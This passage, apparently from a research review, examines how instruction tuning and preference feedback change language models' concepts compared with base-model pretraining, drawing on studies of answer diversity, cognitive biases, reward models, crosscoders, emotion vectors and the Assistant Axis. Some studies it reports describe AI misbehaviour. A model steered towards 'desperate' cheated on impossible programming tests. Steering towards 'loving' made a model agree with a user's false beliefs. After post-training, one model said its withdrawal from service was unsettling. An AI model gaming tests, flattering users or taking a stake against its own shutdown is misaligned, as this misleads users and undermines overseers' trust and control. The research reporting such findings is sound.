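Instruction tuning had the largest effect on variety in both Think and Instruct. Think's example answers came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources, which may explain why Instruct lost less variety during instruction tuning. Think then had little variety left for DPO to remove, and DPO slightly increased it on three mathematics and programming tasks. The effect of preference feedback therefore depends on the model's earlier training.

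Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a set of short programming problems and 83% on instructions with checkable requirements. Stories became much more alike, but a judging model preferred them to the base model's stories over 97% of the time.

Instruction tuning doesn't always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that a model's answers can also be more varied than the data they should match, and that fine-tuning can bring them closer to that data whether they start out too uniform or too varied.

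### Fewer answers or fewer concepts

A model can give less varied answers without losing or merging any concepts. If the probability of a single token follows p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y)), doubling every final vector f(x) doubles the logits. This squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, the same change that typicality bias produces when α/β is 1. The angles between the final vectors stay the same, and linear probes can still read the same concepts from them.

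Real training must do more than this doubling, because a temperature of 2 would exactly undo it, and raising the temperature did little to diversify Murthy and colleagues' simulated populations. Still, the example proves that their results, which come entirely from answers, can't establish that feedback merged the models' concepts.

Changing the prompt can restore much of the variety lost in post-training. *Verbalized Sampling* tested Tulu 3, a model with 70 billion weights, on creative writing. With ordinary prompts, diversity fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after DPO. Diversity stayed at about 15% throughout post-training when the prompt asked for several answers with their probabilities.

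The probabilities may not be essential, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for a list of all the answers worked about as well. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 6% of them when it gave one answer and 93% when it gave up to a hundred. A model that nearly always names the same few US states may therefore still represent the others. These tests are good evidence that the concepts are present, but they can't show whether feedback moved the concepts closer together.

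Internal measurements also suggest that a model's representations can spread over more dimensions while its answers become less varied. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) tracked effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions over which the activations spread, in an 8-billion-weight version of Tulu 3. Effective rank rose during instruction tuning and DPO, the same stages in which the larger version's answers became less varied, and fell during reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The models differ in size, and effective rank doesn't measure the number of concepts, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general collapse of the model's internal distinctions.

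In *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues found that reward training largely preserved the internal patterns associated with two behaviours, repetition and excessive agreement with the user, and mainly changed how the model used them. Instruction tuning changed the patterns much more. These findings are consistent with the reweighting formula but don't follow from it. Also, neither behaviour is a concept like "finch" or "chalk", which different people seem to represent differently.

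## Swapping base models and feedback data

Murthy, Ullman and Hu compared pairs of models that shared a base model, so their results can't show whether the base model matters more than the feedback. In a crossed design, researchers vary both by training each of two base models on each of two post-training datasets, then measure the same property in all four resulting models.

If models with the same base resemble each other most, the property mainly depends on something that differed between the base models. If models with the same post-training data resemble each other most, it mainly depends on that data. If the property appears in only one of the four combinations, neither factor explains it alone.

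### Cognitive biases

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) applied this design to cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. For example, a model shows a framing effect if it prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate.

The researchers used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets. Tulu-2 contains conversations between a user and an assistant, and Flan collects over 1,000 language tasks as single questions and answers. The released version of OLMo had been tuned on Tulu-2 and that of T5 on Flan, so they also trained each base model on the other's dataset, which they call cross-tuning. Both datasets consist of example answers, so the experiment tests instruction tuning and not preference feedback.

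These models were chosen because their released versions had opposite biases. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one test of it, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo scored −0.32.

The study measured 32 biases by comparing answers to pairs of prompts. In a test of anchoring, the neutral prompt asks what percentage of some equipment to allocate to a task. The other prompt asks the same question, but first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where a positive score matches the usual human bias and 0 means no systematic effect.

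The first step varied only the random seed. Three models trained on the same data differed slightly more in their bias scores than in their scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge. Some biases were erratic, such as status-quo bias, on which the three OLMo models tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. Bias scores averaged over the three seeds correlated at 0.49 with those of the released OLMo model and at 0.59 with those of the released T5.

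The second step compared all four combinations, again with three seeds each. The researchers treated a model's bias scores as a vector and asked which way of dividing the models into two groups fits best. One of their measures was the silhouette score. If a is a model's average distance from the others in its group, and b is its average distance from the models in the other group, its silhouette is

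(b − a) / max(a, b).

The average over all models is near 1 when the groups are tight and well separated, and near 0 when the grouping is uninformative. The researchers calculated it from the 32 bias scores and again from 6,000 scores for individual scenarios. They also ran K-means, which finds groups without using information about the base model or the dataset.

| Models grouped by | Silhouette, 32 biases | Silhouette, 6,000 scenarios |
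|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| K-means | 0.104 | 0.052 |
| Random labels | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The models group better by base model than by dataset, and K-means on the scenario scores recovered the base models with two exceptions. But all the silhouettes are low. On the scenario scores, models with the same base were 29.8 apart on average and models with different bases were 31.9 apart, a difference of about 7%.

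In an analysis of variance on the twelve models' published bias scores, the base model accounts for about 20% of the variation, the dataset for 13%, and the particular combination of the two for 11%. The remaining 56% is variation between models that differ only in random seed. With twelve models, chance alone would give the base model and the dataset about 9% each. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. The base model does account for more of the variation than the dataset, the other factor they varied, but the random seed accounts for more than both together.

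Single biases also differ in what they follow, as these averages over three seeds show:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Information bias | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

The framing effect varies with the base model and loss aversion with the dataset. Information bias, the tendency to seek information that can't affect a decision, is strong in only one combination of base model and dataset. Results vary so much between seeds that some of these patterns could be due to chance.

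The training method may also have understated the effect of the data. To save computation, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. They therefore repeated the analysis on six fully tuned models that others had made from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by dataset. This agrees with the main result, but six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so a grouping with no real effect would still score highest one time in ten.

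Biases in judgement are only indirect evidence about concepts, because two models could represent survival and mortality identically and still differ in how the wording affects their choices. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that post-training changes how models read out what they represent, even where their representation of the text stays much the same.

### Love and freedom in reward models

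The same question arises for preference feedback, because developers usually make a reward model by further training a language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether a reward model's scores still depend on the language model it was trained from.

They gave each reward model a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked one-word answers by reward. Half of the 54 prompts asked for the worst thing instead of the best. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", concern the pursuit of individual goals, while communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships with others.

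The researchers tested ten leading reward models, six built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. For the worst thing, the differences were reversed. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations.

The Llama-based models leaned toward agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based models. On average, their ten highest-scoring words included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while those of the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words. In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

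### Tracing the difference to the base models

To find where the difference began, Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to those same words as answers. Both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions showed the same difference as the reward models, so it existed before anyone trained these models on preferences.

A second method uses the reweighting formula for ideal preference training. If such training had turned model p₁ into model p₂, the reward must have been

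r(y) = β log(p₂(y)/p₁(y)) + constant.

This implicit reward can be calculated for almost any two models, even if neither was made from the other. For Gemma and Llama, for example, it describes what a rater would have to prefer for their feedback to turn Gemma into Llama.

The raw formula gives too much weight to words that neither model is likely to produce. If a meaningless string has a probability of 10⁻¹² in one model and 10⁻⁸ in the other, the logarithm of the ratio is 9.2. For a word with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, it is only 1.4. The researchers therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, which gives 0.35 for the word and almost nothing for the string. To check this weighted score, they trained a copy of Gemma to favour ten words about authority, such as "duty". Those ten words received the ten highest weighted scores.

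In the comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score out of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, from 1 to 70 billion weights, and the gap tended to grow with model size. This is strong evidence that the two families differ on this prompt, though it covers only one question and two words.

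### Varying the preference data

The released reward models differ in size and training as well as in their base, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own, starting from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings. They varied the source of the preferences between two collections that don't overlap, and trained on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons.

When the Llama and Gemma versions were trained on 77,000 comparisons from one collection, the gap between them was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. By then, Gemma's version gave more reward than before to words such as "choice", and Llama's gave more to words such as "families", but a gap remained.

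The amount of preference data mattered more than its source, which made little difference. The gap between Llama and Gemma largely disappeared with about 100,000 comparisons, so enough feedback can override the base model here. But a reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B leaned even further towards communion than Gemma's, and the gap between it and Llama's remained even with the most data.

Another group's reward models still showed a large gap between Llama and Gemma after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its original leaning. Christian and colleagues used fixed random seeds in their own runs, so their results don't show how much the gap would vary by chance.

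In RLHF, this kind of bias can enter through both the starting model and the reward model. If both are built from Llama, both may favour "freedom", even if the raters had no preference between freedom and love.

### A cross with human and AI feedback

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) combined different base models with different feedback data and measured the trained language models themselves. They started from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For feedback, they used either HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons that emphasise helpfulness and harmlessness, or UltraFeedback, which comes from AI judgements. They trained each combination once with DPO and once with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, producing eight models.

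The test described awkward situations, such as one in which someone who has baked a cake asks an expert how it tasted, and the expert would give it one star. The model chose among eight replies, such as calling the cake "not amazing". From many such choices, the researchers estimated how much weight a model gives to conveying the truth, to making the listener feel good, and to appearing honest or kind.

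With both sets of feedback, Qwen gave more weight to the truth than Llama did. Both models gave more weight to the truth when trained on UltraFeedback, and more to the listener's feelings when trained on HH-RLHF. The feedback moved the models in the expected directions without making them alike. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training.

PPO was the exception. It brought all four of its models to about the same balance between appearing honest and appearing kind, whatever their base model or feedback data. This is probably because all four trained with the same reward model, ArmoRM, which had learned from parts of both feedback collections. ArmoRM is also one of the six Llama-based reward models that Christian and colleagues examined, so what looks like an effect of feedback may partly be an effect of ArmoRM's own base model.

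### Cases where post-training data override the base model

Other properties depend much more on the post-training data. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) trained four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on two instruction datasets, WildChat (real conversations with a chatbot) and Alpaca (synthetic tasks and answers). It then asked the models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

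About 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive, and models trained on each dataset shifted toward its most common stance. On immigration, training on WildChat raised Llama-3-3B's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Training on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

This is consistent with the result for cognitive biases. An instruction dataset can demonstrate a stance in a single answer, such as one about immigration. A framing effect appears only as a difference between answers to two versions of a question, and a dataset will rarely contain both.

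Preference training on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF then changed the stances less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, although PPO on UltraFeedback raised one model's support on climate change by 0.20. They found that the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances and differed mostly in style, so the raters' choices gave the model little information about which stance to take.

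To test this, the researchers made 9,453 pairs of answers with opposite stances. DPO now shifted the model strongly when the preferred stance was already common in its answers, but only partway when it was rare. PPO hardly changed the model's stance on immigration, but a weaker penalty for departing from the starting model allowed larger shifts. Whether feedback overrides earlier training therefore depends on the base model, the algorithm and how much the paired answers differ.

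Several other studies report strong effects of post-training:

- *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three base models along five post-training paths. On political questions that the training data covered, the average strength of party preference was almost identical in all three, between 35.4 and 35.6 on the study's scale.
- *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) traced 29 models back to their base models. It compared the questions on which each model gives in to a user's stated opinion. The similarity between base and final model had a median of 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match, so post-training almost entirely determined where a model gives in.
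- Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, trained models to show compassion for animals before ordinary post-training. Models that then trained on programming scored 32 percentage points higher on English compassion questions than models that trained on general helpfulness.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal research update, examined traits that Gemini 3 Flash has after instruction tuning and Olmo 3 lacks. One trait was doubting that the year is 2026. The researchers trained Gemini's base model on 10,000 of Olmo's training prompts, paired with either Olmo's original answers or answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model still doubted the year after training on Gemini's answers, but not after training on Olmo's. Swapping only the answers to the 734 prompts involving dates was enough to add or remove this doubt, but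 deleting those prompts had almost no effect.

By contrast, how much distress a model expressed when a user repeatedly said it was wrong depended little on which model had written its training answers. After training on the same Olmo data, Gemini's base model expressed more distress than Olmo's, which suggests a difference from pretraining. The researchers didn't train Olmo's base model on Gemini's answers, so one of the four combinations is untested.

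### What "base model" bundles together

OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, tokenizer, pretraining text and other training details, any of which could explain why their biases differ. OLMo was trained to predict the next token, while T5 was trained to fill gaps in text and has a separate encoder that reads the whole prompt in both directions. Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B are much closer in design, yet the biases of their tuned versions still grouped by base model. This makes pretraining text a more plausible cause, though six models are too few to be sure.

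Christian and colleagues and Murthy, Zhao and colleagues started their training from instruction-tuned models, so "base model" in their experiments also includes the effect of the developer's example answers. Those answers can't be the only source of the lean towards agency or communion, because it also appears in the purely pretrained Llama and Gemma. There is no comparable evidence for the politeness results.

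Base models can also differ because of chance in pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues repeated the tuning with different seeds, but each base model came from a single pretraining run. A second OLMo, pretrained with the same architecture and text but a different seed, might have different biases.

Separating these causes requires another swap, before post-training. Researchers could train two architectures on each of two corpora, with the same tokenizer and optimizer, giving four kinds of base model. Using three pretraining seeds for each kind would make twelve base models, and training each on two sets of feedback would make 24 finished models. The preference for "freedom" over "love" would come from the text if it followed the corpus across both architectures, or from the network if it followed the architecture across both corpora. Testing the tokenizer's effect would take further runs. Researchers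 could then use linear probes to test whether the models also represent the two concepts differently internally or only use them differently.

None of these studies includes the full experiment, but two change only the pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained models with the same architecture and 6.9 billion weights on text with different amounts of writing about AI. Adding documents in which AI systems behave well lowered a measure of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened the effects of the added text but didn't eliminate them.

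*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) changed only the last part of the pretraining text and then post-trained the models. The change consistently affected how post-training altered refusals. The models' ranking on agreement with the user's opinions reversed depending on whether the researchers scored probabilities or written answers, so they do not claim an effect on agreement.

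## Following one model through its training stages

Researchers can save copies of one model as it trains, called checkpoints, and look for when a concept appears or changes. Experiments that swap base models and feedback data compare models only after training has finished. The architecture and tokenizer stay the same across checkpoints, so a difference between two checkpoints must come from the training between them.

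### Grammatical features during pretraining

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) followed Pythia-1B as it learned to make verbs agree with their subjects, such as choosing "are" and not "is" after "The women". After 128 million tokens of pretraining, the model did little better than guessing. After 4 billion, it was right more than 90% of the time.

The researchers trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of three checkpoints, saved after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Most of its 16,384 features have nothing to do with agreement, so they measured how much each feature affects the choice of verb. Let

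m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb).

A feature's indirect effect, IE, is the amount by which m rises when the feature is set to zero. It is positive if the feature was helping the model choose correctly. The relative indirect effect at a checkpoint c is that checkpoint's share of the total:

RelIE_c = |IE_c| / (|IE_1B| + |IE_4B| + |IE_286B|).

If removing a feature raises m by 0.2, 1.2 and 0.6 at the three checkpoints, its scores are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. These are some of the features they found:

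| What the feature responds to | 1B | 4B | 286B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The feature for plural nouns for people had almost no effect at 1 billion tokens. Its share of the effect was largest at 4 billion tokens and smaller at the end of training. This feature covers a whole class of subjects that take a plural verb, while the feature for "ans" covers only words that contain those letters. Accuracy hardly changed between 4 and 286 billion tokens, but the features behind it did, so testing only the model's answers would not have revealed this change. One exception to the trend is the feature for "woman", which lost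 most of its share and then regained some of it.

A score of 0.99 means that nearly all of a feature's effect came at one checkpoint, but the effect may still be small. Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, so they may not be causal, and labelled the features by reading examples. A crosscoder also gives each feature a single activation value on a given text, shared by all the checkpoints. If a detector for "women" gradually widened to cover all plural nouns for people, it would probably appear as two features, one fading and one growing. The results therefore can't show whether one feature replaced another or a single feature gradually became more general.

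The same method shows that languages came to share features in BLOOM, a multilingual model, as it trained. After 6 billion tokens, one feature responded to main verbs only in English, but another already responded to words for "boss" in five languages. By 341 billion tokens, languages written in the Latin alphabet shared many more of their most important agreement features. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and most of those Hindi shared were for punctuation. The researchers point to grammar as one reason, because Hindi verbs sometimes agree with the object. The amount of text in each language could also matter, and the two effects can't be separated by following a single training run.

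### When the loss is sensitive to a concept

A probe can show when a concept becomes readable, but not whether next-token prediction was pushing the model towards that concept at the time. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of that push, called Concept Energy.

For each prediction, they compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the activation vector. This shows which small changes to the activations would alter the loss most. They then take the k directions that a linear probe uses to read the concept, and find the fraction π of the gradients' total squared length that lies along them. If the activation vector has d entries, k random directions would capture a fraction k/d on average. The engagement of the concept is

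log₂(π / (k/d)).

Concept Energy is this value minus the engagement of a control probe. The control probe learns a random label for each word, so it can succeed only by memorising words.

Suppose a probe uses 10 directions out of 2,000, so the expected share is 0.5%. If the concept's directions capture 4%, or 8 times the expected share, the concept's engagement is log₂ 8 = 3. If the control's directions capture 2%, its engagement is log₂ 4 = 2. The Concept Energy is the difference, 1, which means the loss is twice as sensitive along the concept's directions as along the control's.

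Wang and colleagues measured 12 properties, including parts of speech, types of named entity and word frequency, at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Concept Energy reached its first peak before the probe's performance rose most steeply for 11 of the 12 properties in Pythia-410M and 9 in Pythia-1B. For the properties with discrete categories, Concept Energy mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000, or roughly 130 million to 2 billion tokens. Pythia-1B's agreement accuracy also began to rise in this period.

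The order depends on how one defines the peak. Energy came earlier for 8 properties in one model and 7 in the other when measured by the highest peak instead of the first. It came earlier for only 4 in each model when measured by the point at which half of the total energy had accumulated. About 45% of the layers' curves had more than one peak, so there may be no single moment at which a model learns a concept.

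In Pythia-410M, a probe could detect whether the next verb should be singular or plural well before the model's choices reflected this information. The probe improved fastest around step 300, close to the first energy peak, while the model's accuracy at choosing the verb improved fastest around step 1,400. The two tests used different sentences, which may account for some of the gap.

The reverse happened with word frequency. At step 128, Pythia-1B's predictions were closest to the overall frequencies of words, and they moved away as the model learned to use context. A probe could still read the frequencies for the rest of training, so a concept can stay present after its direct influence on the output has declined. Concept Energy doesn't measure whether the model relies on a concept either, the researchers warn, because a high value means only that the loss would respond to a change in the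 activations.

### When a feature really is "chat-only"

To study what changes after pretraining, researchers usually compare a base model with the chat model made from it. When they use a crosscoder, they label a feature chat-only if its direction in the base model has almost no length. Minder and colleagues show that when crosscoders are trained in the original way, many of the features labeled chat-only are present in both models.

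The original method penalises each feature by its amount multiplied by the combined length of its two directions. This can shrink a shared feature to zero in one model. Suppose a feature's amount is always 0 or 1, and it contributes a length a to a model's activations. The crosscoder chooses a length ℓ to minimise

(a − ℓ)² + λℓ,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The best choice is a − λ/2, or 0 if that is negative. With λ at 0.4, a contribution of 1 in the chat model gives a length of 0.8, and a contribution of 0.15 in the base model gives a length of 0. The feature looks chat-only, although the base model has a weaker version of it.

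The other artefact comes from splitting. A shared feature with directions of length 1 in both models incurs a penalty of 2 when its amount is 1. If the crosscoder uses one feature for the chat model and another for the base model, each incurs a penalty of 1. The total is also 2, so the penalty does not favour the shared version. The researchers found such pairs, in which a chat-only and a base-only feature had directions with a cosine similarity of 1.

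To detect both problems, they take a supposedly chat-only feature and ask how well it explains the base model's activations after all. If f(x) is the feature's amount on text x, d is its direction in the chat model and h(x) is the base model's activation vector, they find the number β that minimises

Σ ‖β f(x) d − h(x)‖².

They do the same with the chat model's activations and divide the base model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means that only the chat model has the feature, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. The crosscoder separates each activation vector into a part it reconstructs and an error, so the researchers also calculate the ratio for each part. A feature that shrank to zero shows up in the base model's error, while one that split shows up in the reconstruction because other features now represent it.

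In Gemma 2 2B, the original method produced 3,176 chat-only features, and most failed these tests. The researchers then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only a limited number of the strongest features in each batch and doesn't penalise the length of their directions. Without that penalty, weak directions aren't pushed to zero. A split feature also takes up two of the limited places instead of one. Most of the features this crosscoder identified as chat-only passed the tests.

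They also tested whether such features account for the chat model's behaviour by adding them to the base model's activations and passing the result through the chat model's remaining layers. At the start of an answer, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 highest-ranked features removed 50% of the difference from the chat model's predictions, and the other half removed 6%. Over whole answers, all of the crosscoder's features together removed only 59%, so they miss a good deal of what chat training changed.

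The concepts that remain after the correction mostly concern the conversation. One feature responds when the user states something false. Another responds to questions about the model's own feelings and experiences, and is more than three times as active for "When were you scared?" as for "When are people scared?" Others respond to missing information, requests to summarise or rewrite, and the length of answer the user wants. Refusal involves several features, including one for requests for harmful instructions and one for stereotypes, which responded to an insult about French people but not to a question about building a bomb.

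About 40% of the chat-only features respond mainly to the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. When the researchers replaced the base model's activations with the chat model's at those markers alone, the resulting predictions were at least as close to the chat model's as when they used the more chat-specific half of the features instead. Much of the difference between the two models therefore arises at these few markers.

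Even a feature that passes every test may not be a new concept, because the crosscoder can't distinguish a direction that chat training created from an existing one that now activates in different circumstances. For example, a base model trained on many arguments can probably represent that a speaker is wrong. Chat training may have made that representation active at the start of the model's reply.

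### Drift at each stage of post-training

*Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) compares the base, instruction-tuned, DPO and final versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B, to measure each stage of post-training separately. The last stage, which produces the final version, is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

They compress each layer's activations to 50 dimensions while keeping neighbouring tokens together, then look for dense clusters of tokens. Each cluster counts as a concept, and tokens in sparse regions belong to no cluster. A cluster can be curved, like a circle of months, so a concept doesn't have to be a single direction.

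To compare two versions of the model, they consider every pair of tokens. Let P_ic be the degree to which token i belongs to cluster c in the first version. The similarity of tokens i and j in that version is

s_ij = 1 − ½ Σ_c |P_ic − P_jc|.

The similarity of a pair of tokens is 1 if they belong to the same clusters to the same degree, and 0 if they belong fully to different ones. The alignment score is 1 minus the average difference between each pair's similarity in one version and its similarity in the other.

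The score between the DPO and final versions was about 0.85 across most layers, so reinforcement learning left most of the clusters as they were. Instruction tuning changed the clusters most. This agrees with the finding that it had the largest effect on the variety of Olmo 3's answers, though that finding is about the model's output rather than its internal clusters. The scores generally stayed above 0.8 even in comparisons with the base model, and Specht and colleagues conclude that most concepts form during pretraining.

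A score of 0.8 is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because unrelated clusterings also score above 0. The measure counts two tokens as perfectly similar if neither belongs to a cluster, and in later layers about 60% of tokens belong to none. If each version left a random 60% of tokens unclustered and divided the rest among many small clusters, two unrelated versions would score about 0.64.

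The researchers may also have missed some of the change because they used sentences from Wikipedia, which contain no user-turn markers and no requests to refuse. Chat-only features such as those in Gemma would mostly be inactive on this text. The results are good evidence that post-training preserves how a model represents encyclopedic text, but weaker evidence about how it represents a conversation.

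The change was also uneven across the 32 layers. Alignment fell between layers 14 and 15 in most comparisons, stayed low until about layer 22, and then recovered. When the researchers matched clusters between the instruction-tuned and DPO versions, the pairs at layer 14 mostly made sense, but one of the best matches at layer 15 paired the beginnings of names with equality symbols. Averaging over all layers would hide these differences and make DPO appear to change almost nothing.

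### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training. They work at Anthropic, which developed the model.

The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. An emotion's vector is the average over its stories minus the average over all the emotions. The researchers then removed from these vectors the directions in which activations vary most on emotionally neutral text, because these could reflect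 topic or style.

The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation as well as to words for emotions. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller. When the dose changed from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, activity along the "terrified" vector rose in the later layers, although the user sounded just as cheerful.

The arrangement of the emotions resembles the one psychologists find in people. The main direction of variation runs from unpleasant to pleasant and correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness. The second separates intense emotions from quiet ones, with a correlation of 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising and expect a simple embedding model to show something similar. If so, training on text in which people write about emotions is enough to produce the arrangement, without a large Transformer or feedback.

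These representations also affect the model's behavior. In seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered towards it. Steering towards "loving" made the model more likely to go along with a user's false beliefs, and steering away from it made the model harsher.

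To see what post-training changed, the researchers gave the base and final models the same prompts and measured how active the emotion vectors were at the last token before the reply. In the final model, the vectors for "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable" and "gloomy" were more active, and those for "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" were less active. Post-training therefore moved the model away from both strong enthusiasm and hostility.

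Across the emotions, the model's activity before and after post-training had a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. The changes were similar for both kinds of prompt, with a correlation of 0.90, so post-training seems to have made much the same adjustment to both, but a larger one on the challenging prompts. The differences grew in later layers, which prepare the reply. On a question about Anthropic withdrawing the model from service, for example, post-training made "brooding" strongly active and reduced "cheerful", and the reply changed from calm acceptance to saying that obsolescence was unsettling.

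This is a change in how the model uses its emotion concepts. The researchers could hardly have found any other kind of change, because they applied the same vectors to both models and didn't test whether post-training had moved the directions themselves. They cite other evidence that representations in Sonnet 4.5 are stable across post-training, and the high correlations are consistent with that. But if post-training had created an emotion-like concept with no ordinary name, a list of 171 English words would not have included it.

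In its reply to the question about withdrawal, the base model described itself as an AI assistant made by Anthropic. Its pretraining text presumably included conversations with AI systems or descriptions of them, so some of what the model seems to have learned from human writing may come from earlier chatbots.

### The Assistant Axis in base models

A chat model normally answers as a helpful AI assistant, but it can also play a pirate or a judge. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) represent such characters.

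The researchers listed 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and oracle. For each role, they wrote five instructions to play it and combined each with 240 questions, giving 1,200 answers. Another model judged whether each answer was in character, and they averaged the activations over the answers that were. This gave at least one vector for each role that a model played well enough.

The main direction of variation among the vectors was almost the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at the other. The models' ordinary assistant behaviour was close to the evaluators' end. The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average activation during ordinary answers minus the average over the roles.

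Steering the models along the axis changes their behaviour. When told to act as an economist, Qwen still said it was a language model. When the researchers steered it away from the Assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering towards the Assistant end made the models less likely to comply when a prompt assigned them a character who would give harmful advice.

Two experiments tested whether the axis existed before post-training. In one, Lu and colleagues ran the chat version's answers through the base version of Gemma and repeated the analysis. The main directions were nearly identical to those in the chat version. This shows that the base model distinguishes the characters when it reads their words, which is unsurprising because a pirate and a consultant use different words.

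In the other, more informative experiment, the researchers used the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to steer the base versions. They gave the base models openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", which don't specify who is speaking, and collected 400 completions at each steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant produced more speakers who were therapists, consultants or other people in supportive professions, and fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful.

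The direction that marks the AI assistant in a chat model therefore also marks a kind of helpful human in a base model. The associations differed between the two models. Steering made Gemma's speakers less outgoing and less anxious, and Llama's less creative and less curious. Lu and colleagues suggest that post-training builds on these existing characters and later adds other associations, such as being an AI. They didn't test intermediate checkpoints, so it isn't clear whether the new associations came from training on example answers or from preference feedback.

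After post-training, the model can still drift away from the Assistant end of the axis. In long simulated conversations, the models stayed near that end when the user wanted help with programming or writing. They drifted away when the user talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own awareness. The user's latest message predicted the models' position on the axis well, but not how far they had moved since the previous reply.

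### The persona selection model

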